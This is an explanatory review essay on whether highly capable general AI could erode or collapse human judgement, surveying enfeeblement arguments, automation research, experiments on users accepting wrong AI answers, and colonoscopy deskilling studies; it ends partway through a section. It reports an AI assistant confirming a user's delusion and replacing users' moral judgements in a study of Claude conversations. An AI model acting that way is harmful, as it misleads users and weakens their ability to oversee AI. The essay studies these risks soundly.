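# Whether a highly capable general AI could collapse human judgement across cognitive tasks

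## What is the claim, and what would have to be true?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming, diagnosis and planning, whereas older software did one. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people already use such systems. Several philosophers and AI researchers conjecture that if a very capable general AI is always at hand and usually right, people may stop judging for themselves in every domain, and after long enough without practice may lose the ability to do so. This could happen even if the AI works properly and has no hostile aims. Good advice may even make it more likely, since people have little reason to check it.

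Krook (2025) presents the boldest version of the claim in *When Autonomy Breaks*. Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do a wide range of human tasks, that always acts in humanity's best interests. As it outperforms people in one area after another, those who still decide for themselves get worse results, so fewer and fewer do. Krook compares the end state to a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well. Here the AI is the guardian of the whole human race, which loses its capacity for critical thinking and decision-making through disuse.

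### What judgement is

Judgement is the ability to reach and defend a conclusion that no rule settles. Adding up a column of figures takes none, because the rules of arithmetic fix the answer, but reading a chest scan often takes a good deal. Suppose a radiologist finds a small shadow on the lung of an eighty-year-old patient. She has to form a view on whether it is an old scar or an early cancer. If an AI system has already marked the shadow as harmless, she has to check that reading against the image and the patient's history, and finding the fault in an answer that looks finished is a different skill from producing one. Someone then has to decide whether the chance that a biopsy might catch a cancer early matters more than the risk that it might injure a frail patient who would have died of something else, which the image cannot settle.

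*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which compares AI with human experts, identifies the lasting human contribution as "knowing what to want and being able to verify what one gets". This includes deciding what matters and checking answers, but not forming a view. Much of the dispute depends on whether people can keep checking kinds of answers they no longer produce. The paper treats verification as a skill that people must deliberately maintain for their approval to mean anything.

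Judgement is also narrower than autonomy, the word that much of the literature uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which means having one's own values and the freedom and ability to act on them. Both rest on what the report calls competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation. Judgement is part of competence. The difference matters because someone can lose autonomy without losing judgement. Similarly, someone who takes taxis for a month has handed over the driving but can still drive. Krook's guardian would take away people's say over their lives on the first day, but whether people would also lose the ability to take it back is a separate, empirical question.

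### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak version of the conjecture is that some skills fade when AI does the work. Earlier tools provide plenty of precedent for this, and people could still be better off overall, as they may be with calculators.

The strong version of the claim is that human judgement could collapse, meaning a large loss that spans domains, feeds on itself and is hard to reverse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, describes how this might happen. People hand over navigation, then writing, then financial and career decisions, and each step is sensible on its own. They lose practical skills and the ability to recognise when a recommendation is inappropriate, so they depend on the AI more, which erodes both further. Grey and Segerie argue that past some threshold, society may have dismantled so much of what it needs to function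 without AI that going back becomes practically impossible. They support the early steps with the example of satellite navigation and spatial reasoning, but they don't estimate where the threshold lies, and they extrapolate from the decline of one skill to general helplessness.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the argument comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers had automated these systems partly because they considered human operators unreliable and inefficient. Operators kept the tasks that designers could not automate, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines a person's ability to do either.

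When an experienced operator takes manual control of an automated process, he can shift it to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and sends it oscillating around the target. Physical skills like this deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent a long time only monitoring may be a novice again. He also takes over when something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual. His knowledge deteriorates too, because people recall readily what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that nobody could expect later generations of operators to have those skills.

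Monitoring is also a problem. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge thought it a more serious difficulty that, when designers install a computer because human judgement is inadequate for a task, the human monitor has no basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. She called the monitor's task impossible. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

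Bainbridge's operators differed from the users of a general AI in ways that weaken the case for the strong claim. Each of them worked on a particular process, and losing skill at running a boiler does not affect the rest of a person's thinking. They could also be determined to keep their skills. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She also thought there were remedies, such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift or practice on a simulator.

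The wider fear got its name much later. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) traces "enfeeblement" to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book *Human Compatible* pictured humanity as passengers on a cruise ship crewed by machines. Russell's mechanism differs from Bainbridge's. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and argued that they did so because they had to. Schools, grades and prizes all reward learning because societies need skilled people. If that need disappeared, he said, the culture around it might decay very quickly unless people acted to prevent it. He pointed to E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everybody and hardly anyone does anything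 with a purpose.

People could end up without a skill in two ways. Bainbridge mainly described deskilling, in which people lose a skill because they stop practising it. Russell mainly described failure to acquire, in which people never develop a skill because AI did the work that would have taught them. The second may be harder to notice because they have no earlier level of skill to compare with.

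Catalogues of AI risk regularly included enfeeblement from 2020, though writers disagreed about what kind of risk it was. Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), classed it as a social condition that makes other disasters more likely, because people whose decision-making has weakened may mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherit. Hendrycks and Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), listed it among eight speculative hazards and gave it an economic cause. They described organisations ceding control to AI to keep up with one another, displaced workers struggling to return to work, and people having few incentives to learn. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) added dependence on AI for basic needs. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published risks, listed becoming "cognitively enfeebled"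 as one of several possible results under the loss of human agency and autonomy.

Most of these works treat judgement as one item among several, but *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (Eisikovits, 2023) put it at the centre. Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, dismissed stories of AI wiping out humanity as science fiction and proposed a danger that is existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He argued that people are creatures who make judgements, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, and that the fewer they make, the worse they are likely to become at making them. In his view, humanity would survive this in a diminished form.

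His essay presents the mechanism as plausible but does not measure it. One of his premises is also out of date. In 2023 he could describe AI applications as carrying out specific tasks and making no broad judgements, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* now finds that AI has passed documented expert baselines across a broad range of bounded, well-specified cognitive tasks. This weakens his case against the more dramatic scenarios but strengthens his worry about judgement, because people can now hand over far more of it to AI.

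Rousse extends the claim furthest beyond ordinary skills, to the capacity to care, by which he means being drawn into the world so that some things matter more than others. He breaks this capacity into four skills people can practise: being open to what calls for attention, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and coordinating promises and requests with other people. In his view, someone who lets an AI draft their positions and arguments skips the work of turning unease into conviction. If he is right, deciding what matters is at risk, as well as forming a view and checking. But his argument is philosophical, and he reports no data on whether people who use AI heavily come to care less.

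Technical AI researchers have paid the subject little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Among roughly 18,000 papers from 2025, they found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health. They found none on deskilling in the whole period. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and researchers who study human skill tend to publish in medicine, psychology and education.

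### Five conditions

The strong claim combines several claims that could each be true or false separately. It holds only if all of the following are true.

1. People rely on AI without checking it. Handing mental work to a tool or another person is cognitive offloading, and it is often harmless. The trouble starts with automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong. The delegation share, the fraction of tasks that a person or group hands to AI, would also have to be high.
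2. Reliance lowers unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task after the AI has gone. This has to happen both to people who already had the skill and to people still learning it.
3. The loss reaches every kind of judgement. It has to extend beyond the tasks that people delegate most, and to take in checking and deciding what matters as well as forming a view.
4. The loss feeds on itself and resists reversal. In its sharpest form this means a tipping point, a level of AI capability or delegation beyond which a small change produces a large, lasting loss.
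5. Nothing that people or institutions do stops it. Schools, employers, professional bodies, governments and the designers of AI systems would all have to fail, or never try.

If any one of these conditions fails, the result is milder than collapse. If the second fails, people depend on AI but can still do the work themselves, like the passenger in the taxi. If the third fails, they lose particular skills but keep their judgement elsewhere. If the loss does not reinforce itself, it may level off, or reverse once people start practising again.

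The strong claim requires all five conditions to hold, so it can be unlikely even if each condition is likely. Someone who gives each condition a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 17% (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). At 90% each, the figure is 59%. These percentages are only illustrations, and the assumption that the earlier conditions hold matters because the conditions are probably not independent. A society that has stopped checking AI and lost much of its skill may also be worse at noticing the problem, which would make the fifth condition more likely.

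Krook lists four assumptions of his own, which overlap only partly with these five. He assumes that people are autonomous and that no reward could make up for losing autonomy; that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks; that people will outsource decisions until deciding for themselves becomes illogical; and that institutions will then come to resist human decision-making. The last two concern reliance and how hard it would be to turn back. He does not list the assumptions that disuse destroys ability or that the damage spreads from one domain to the rest. Krook treats deskilling as a consequence of outsourcing, but it is the part of the claim that most needs evidence.

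Krook's first assumption concerns how bad a collapse would be, which is a separate question from whether it would happen. All five conditions could hold and the result might still not be a catastrophe, if AI judged better than people ever had and kept serving them well. Krook answers that a contented slave is still a slave. Others worry that people without judgement could not oversee the AI at all.

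### Who expects what

Krook expects something close to full collapse, and Grey and Segerie regard it as a real possibility once dependence passes their threshold. Russell thinks a deliberate change of culture could prevent it. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, describes three possible futures: a partnership in which people and AI each supply what the other lacks, a split between those with powerful AI agents and those without, and a slow slide into dependency. It treats the slide as the default unless people intervene.

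Others expect losses without predicting collapse. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) holds that critical thinking, recall, creativity and professional judgement may weaken without sustained practice, and that individual habits can together change teams, organisations and societies. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines an economic model in which AI use erodes general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community and grows as a by-product of people's own learning. It judges the risk serious but conditional, because the central result depends on how much people reduce their own effort when AI is available, which the modellers did not measure.

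Others, such as the philosopher Andy Clark, expect gains. *Cognitive Debt* summarises his argument that humans have always been hybrid thinkers who use tools as part of their minds, so losing some unaided ability is an old trade-off and often a good one. In his best example, human players of the board game Go became more inventive after AI programs revealed new strategies, and explored lines of play they had neglected. This shows that superior AI need not make people passive. But Go players still choose their own moves in competition, so the example is better evidence about people who learn from AI while continuing to practise than about people who let AI play for them.

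The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest official assessment, takes a position nearer the middle. Bengio and colleagues wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They find emerging evidence that AI affects individuals. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower a few months after AI support was introduced. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. A survey of 666 people linked heavier use of AI tools to lower self-assessed critical thinking, but this correlation cannot show whether AI use caused the lower scores. Bengio and colleagues say the research is at an early stage and needs further studies to support it.

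They are much more guarded about society-wide effects. They report arguments that weaker decision-making could impair oversight of AI in critical sectors, and that individual losses could accumulate until they cross a threshold and trigger wider damage. They call these possibilities "highly speculative", more because evidence is missing than because the evidence is reassuring. Researchers have little access to data on how people use AI, few studies follow users over long periods, and there is no agreed definition of autonomy in this setting. In 2020 Critch and Krueger asked for agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory, tracked over time to reveal any general decline. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that methods for detecting such society-wide effects were still lacking.

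## Do people keep checking an AI that is usually right?

The first of the five conditions is that people rely on AI without checking it. This is often reasonable, because checking takes time and most of the answers are right. We therefore can't infer much about someone's judgement from an unchecked answer unless we know whether checking it would have been worth the effort.

### When checking pays

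Suppose an AI gives a right answer with probability r, its reliability. If an answer is wrong, a person who checks it has a chance d of noticing. An error that gets through costs L, and the check itself costs c, in the same units. The average gain from checking one answer is then

(1 − r) × d × L − c

The first part is the loss that checking prevents, which is the AI's error rate times the chance that the person notices an error times the loss the error would have caused. In the three cases below, an error causes a loss of 100 and a check causes a loss of 2.

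| Reliability (r) | Chance of catching an error (d) | Loss prevented | Cost of checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The AI is more reliable in the second case than in the first, and above 96% reliability checking is no longer worth the effort, even though the person is no lazier or more trusting. In the third case the AI is no better than in the first, but the person knows less about the subject and misses four errors out of five, so checking isn't worth the effort either. If people lose skill through disuse, they catch fewer errors (d falls) and have less reason to check.

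The formula helps separate sensible reliance from automation bias. Someone relies sensibly when they accept an answer because a check would cost more than it would be likely to save. In automation bias, the evidence against the answer is already available, so c is close to zero, d is high, and checking is worthwhile at any reliability short of perfect. A radiologist who doesn't order a second scan after the AI reports a clear one may be relying sensibly, but if she agrees that the scan is clear when a shadow is plainly visible, she is showing automation bias. If an error costs 1,000 instead of 100, checking the 98% reliable AI gains 8, so a sensible person might check a contract but not a routine email. Even a little extra effort can put people off, as in the error-correction experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe.

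People who stop checking as an AI becomes more reliable can still end up better off. Someone who checks the 90% reliable AI loses an average of 7 per answer, 5 from errors they miss and 2 from the effort of checking. Someone who never checks the 98% reliable AI loses an average of only 2. So the first condition could be met without anybody making a mistake, which makes it harder to prevent.

The formula leaves out the practice that people get from checking, which may matter more over a career than any single error it catches. It also assumes that people know how reliable the AI is, but those who never check seldom find its errors and may come to think it better than it is. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay that he credits partly to AI chatbots, Stein uses the term "learned carelessness" for the habit of checking less because past checks found no errors. Checking less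 is sensible while the AI stays as good as it was, but dangerous when it is given a kind of question it handles badly.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

To find out whether people check an AI when they should, researchers need to know which of its answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, therefore controlled the AI's errors in three experiments at the Wharton School with a total of 1,372 participants. Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the participant has to work out the price of the ball. Many people first think it is 10 cents, but it is 5.

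Participants could consult a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It briefly explained each answer.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without an assistant. The rest had one and consulted it on just over half the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong.

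The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the assistant misled. More than half of the unaided answers were also wrong, and the assistant gave the most tempting wrong answer, so some participants would have chosen it without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Participants consulted the assistant on about 53% of the questions it got wrong. If having it available made no difference when they didn't consult it, accuracy fell by roughly 27 percentage points on the questions where they did, which means wrong advice replaced a right answer in about a quarter of those cases.

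Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps thinking and uses the AI as an aid. But they infer surrender from the final answer, so a participant who worked through the problem and made the same mistake as the AI would count as having surrendered, just like one who never thought about it.

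The questions also need no judgement in the sense used here, because arithmetic settles them. That makes the result more worrying, since a participant could have exposed the error with a line of working, but the low stakes for participants make it less so. The assistant also didn't make them worse off overall. If its answers were right exactly half the time, people with access averaged about 51%, slightly better than those without. If they had behaved the same way with other assistants, they would have gained from any that was right more than about 36% of the time. Commercial AI systems are right far more often than that on questions of this kind, so following them is often reasonable, even for someone who does so carelessly.

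Participants' confidence is harder to defend. People with the assistant were 77.0% confident on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they met more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked for confidence on each question separately, participants were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong. Doubt usually prompts people to check an answer, but the assistant's errors did not make these participants doubtful. Still, the answers people felt surer of were more likely to be right.

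In *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, Dolan (2025) also describes research in which people using AI scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but significantly overestimated their scores. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

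Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 people in their second experiment only 30 seconds per question. Time pressure reduced accuracy generally, and hurried people who used the assistant at least twice did especially badly when it was wrong, answering 12.1% of questions correctly. When it was right, they answered 71.3% correctly, far more than people under the same time pressure did on their own. So people in a hurry have the most to gain from an accurate AI, but they are also badly placed to notice its mistakes.

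The third experiment tested whether people check more when they have a reason to. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. It also followed the assistant's right answers slightly more often, so it was more discerning rather than just more distrustful of the AI.

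They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Each participant also answered one question without the assistant, which gives a baseline for measuring the harm done by wrong advice. The group with rewards and feedback got 64.2% right alone and 45.5% right when the assistant was wrong, a gap of about 19 points. In the other group the gap was about 12 points (42.4% against 30.7%). With only one unaided question per person, the difference between the gaps may be due to chance, but there's no sign that trying harder reduced the harm. The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. This matters because employers can pay for accuracy, but outside a laboratory people seldom learn within seconds that an AI has misled them.

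People varied a good deal in how susceptible they were to the AI's errors. In the first experiment, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. An average across society could therefore hide a large group that checks well and another that hardly checks.

### What workers say about their own checking

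Puzzles with a planted error give little evidence of when people check AI output at work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who use AI in office and professional jobs. They described 936 tasks they had done with AI and said whether they had thought critically about each one and whether AI had made that thinking easier or harder. Critical thinking here included analysing a problem, combining ideas and evaluating the result.

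Workers who had more confidence in the AI on a task reported less critical thinking. Those with more confidence in their own ability reported more critical thinking and tended to find it more effortful, especially when evaluating and applying the AI's output. Many described a shift from doing the work to overseeing it. They spent less time gathering information and more time verifying it, or saved effort on a first draft and spent some of it adapting the draft to their needs.

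The workers' reasons for not checking fit the formula quite well. Some didn't know a check was needed, which amounts to overestimating r. Others lacked time or thought checking fell outside their job, so they faced a high c or did not bear the loss L themselves. Others didn't know the subject well enough to improve the AI's answer, which suggests a low d. Workers checked when they wanted better work, feared a bad outcome or hoped to develop their own skills. Developing skills is a reason to check even when the formula gives a negative answer.

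The survey recorded what people believe they did, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether the answers were right. A worker who remembers little effort may have checked quickly and well, and one who uses an AI's draft unchanged may have judged it carefully first, as Lee and colleagues point out. The survey also cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Perhaps people who dislike checking become confident in AI because they rarely see it fail. Or perhaps workers are confident only on tasks where the AI is reliable, in which case the correlation reflects sensible reliance. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare workers' confidence with the AI's real accuracy on each task. Thinking less critically about a task today also does not necessarily mean being less able to do it later.

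A larger study seemed to strengthen this evidence but no longer does. In April 2026 the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a paper by Sarah Baldeo on 1,923 adults who had used AI for ten simulated work tasks. According to the press release, carried in Business News This Week's *Overreliance on AI Programs May Undermine Confidence at Work*, 58% agreed that AI "did most of the thinking", and those people reported less confidence in their own reasoning. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reports that critics found that the bars in one chart did not match their labels, and that the paper's title mentioned cognitive harm, which the study hadn't measured.

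The journal has since retracted the paper because Baldeo refused to share her data with its editors, as Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) reported in September. In July, ID Quotient Advisory Group's *Study Suggests That AI May Act as a "Cognitive Amplifier"* (2026) had defended withholding participants' records on grounds of consent and research ethics. Without the data, nobody can tell whether the results are sound. Even if they are, they show only a correlation between relying on AI and feeling less confident. People who already doubted their reasoning may have relied on AI more.

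### Answers that are harder to check

Older worries about automation were mostly about machines that give one output at a time, such as an alarm or a diagnosis. A person can make their own judgement, compare it with the machine's and often find out later which was right. A general AI mostly produces longer answers, which are harder to check.

A long answer contains many claims, so the chance of at least one error is higher than for any single claim. Suppose a legal memo makes 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one memo in three contains a mistake. Yet with the figures used earlier, no single claim is worth checking. A reader who thinks of the AI as "98% reliable" may not realise how often something in the memo is wrong.

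People may also fail to check an AI's answer because they don't know what a good answer looks like. Stein gives the example of an office worker who asks an AI whether a contract clause is enforceable and receives a confident explanation with legal citations. The worker has no standard to compare it with, so judges it by how well it reads. Stein argues that experts are partly protected because they can recognise an implausible recommendation, while non-experts may have no sign that anything needs checking. His explanation is persuasive, but he doesn't measure the difference, and he acknowledges that doctors, too, have sometimes changed correct diagnoses after consulting a computer.

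Some long answers are easier to check than they look, because a programmer can test a program and a reader can look up a citation. But many open-ended questions have several acceptable answers, so disagreeing with the AI does not show that it is wrong. An answer can also be correct but poor. Lee and colleagues note that someone who settles for an adequate answer may have failed to think critically without making an error in the usual sense. Experiments that plant errors in the AI's answers do not detect this kind of failure.

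Personal and moral questions are the extreme case, because a good answer depends on what the person asking cares about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at how people handle such questions in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude over about a week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used AI models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, to replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's, and to lead the user to hand over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values. In a validation test, over 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

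Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example is the AI confirming a user's delusion. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be about 76,000 conversations.

Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. They made up less than 1% of conversations on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. When users handed over moral judgements, they nearly always asked for the AI's verdict outright, for example by asking whether they had been in the wrong, and they seldom disputed it. So these cases were most common in the areas where people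 have least to check an answer against.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. Ratings were well below average when a conversation contained signs that someone had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. They were above average when it contained signs that someone had adopted a false belief. In the formula's terms, these users' chance of catching the error was close to zero. Training AI on such ratings may therefore reward what users fail to notice, although a preference model that the researchers tested neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour.

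This is the best evidence so far on how people hand over judgement in ordinary life, but it covers only one company's product and one conversation at a time. A user who discussed the AI's verdict with a friend or thought it over would look the same as one who obeyed at once. The researchers mostly measured potential for harm because they couldn't see what users valued or did next. They also say that someone can act against their own values in one case without losing the capacity to judge. The problem became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether the AI, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

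### The case that people do discriminate

Sceptics can find a good deal of support in the same studies. Shaw and Nave's participants did not consult the assistant on nearly half the questions. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 used it once or never, and their accuracy barely depended on whether the assistant was right. In the first, people were clearly more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice. With rewards and feedback, participants became much better at telling the two apart within seven questions.

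People also sometimes trust machines too little. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when avoiding it is an error. Someone who reacts this way would not drift into dependence on an AI that was usually right, because they would avoid it after its first visible mistake. But Shaw and Nave also cite a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, which found that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's on structured tasks. Neither tendency alone predicts what people will do with a general AI.

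The checking formula left out the accuracy people lose when they reject right answers. Suppose someone rejects a share d of the AI's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Compared with always following the AI, they gain at most (1 − r) × d in accuracy and lose r × f. These amounts are equal when r = d ÷ (d + f). If the AI is more reliable than that, they would do better by always following it. The table applies this to the rates that Shaw and Nave found among people who had consulted the assistant.

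| Group | Wrong answers rejected (d) | Right answers rejected (f) | Reliability above which always following does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 73% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 56% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 62% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 84% |

Even the group best at telling right answers from wrong ones would have done better by always following an AI that was right 90% of the time. These thresholds overstate the benefit of the participants' checking, because some who rejected a wrong answer then gave another wrong one. Participants might have rejected fewer answers from an AI they knew to be better, so we can't use the table to predict how they would treat one. But it does show how good people's checking has to be before it helps. Someone who catches half the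 errors of an AI that is right 98% of the time improves on it only if they wrongly reject fewer than about one in a hundred of its right answers.

For routine questions, the first condition is likely to hold as AI improves, possibly because people are being sensible. It is less likely to hold where mistakes are serious, experts do the checking and they soon learn whether they were right. Designs that make people think before they see the AI's answer might also help keep people checking. Shaw and Nave's participants used a faulty assistant for a few minutes, and Sharma and colleagues saw conversations one at a time, so neither study can show whether people who use an AI for months learn to recognise its mistakes or stop looking for them.

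## Do people lose skills they already have when AI does the work?

Someone who has stopped checking an AI may still be able to do the work without it. The second condition for collapse is that relying on AI makes people worse at working without it, which is called deskilling when they already had the skill. Researchers have looked for deskilling in doctors, pilots, lawyers and paid volunteers. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

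### What counts as losing a skill

Suppose an analyst gets 70% of her cases right alone and 90% with an AI. If the AI goes offline and she drops back to 70%, she has lost no skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this drop the "tool-removal cost" and distinguishes it from any lasting change in ability.

If a person scored 70% on a task before she started using AI, deskilling would mean that she now scores lower when working alone, and that her score would not have fallen without AI. Many experiments instead compare AI users with people who spent the same time practising without AI. If those people have improved to 75% while she has stayed at 70%, she has missed some practice by using AI, but she is no worse at the task than she was.

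If she really has fallen below 70%, she may have lost some ability, or she may be trying less hard because she is used to having help. People can start trying harder again as soon as the stakes are high enough, but rebuilding lost ability takes practice, so only a loss of ability gives much support to the idea of collapse.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

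*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation, while doctors were getting used to the system.

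The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives it as "about 6%".

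The doctors found as many advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy as before. They found eight cancers in the second period and six in the first. Such findings are too rare to rule out a loss of skill, but there is no sign that the doctors had started to miss the most dangerous growths.

It's hard to know how much of the fall was due to AI, because Budzyń and colleagues had no similar centres without AI to compare with. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed between autumn and winter. If there had been a 4-point fall at centres without AI over the same months, AI could account for only 2 points of the fall in the study.

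Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways the adjustment missed, especially as the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of the whole sample. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Among the known differences between the patients, the second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, and younger people have fewer.

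Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before AI was introduced, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Yet in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. They suggest that doctors in such trials may already have become worse at working without AI, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. But if patients had fewer adenomas after AI was introduced, detection would have been lower both with and without it.

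The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The rate fell by 12 points at the centre that started highest (39.7%) and by less than 1 point at the centre that started lowest (21.7%). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly be regression to the mean, in which a group that did unusually well by luck in one period does less well in the next. That would help explain why rates fell most at the best centres, but it explains the average fall less well, since the researchers did not choose the centres for their high rates.

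In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but describe it as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably finds growths, they argue, doctors may spend less attention on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. That shift would be harmless if hospitals also kept up doctors' ability to work without the tool. The explanation is plausible, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure those other tasks, so nobody knows whether the doctors got better at them. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

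### Later colonoscopy studies

The best later test found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

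| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

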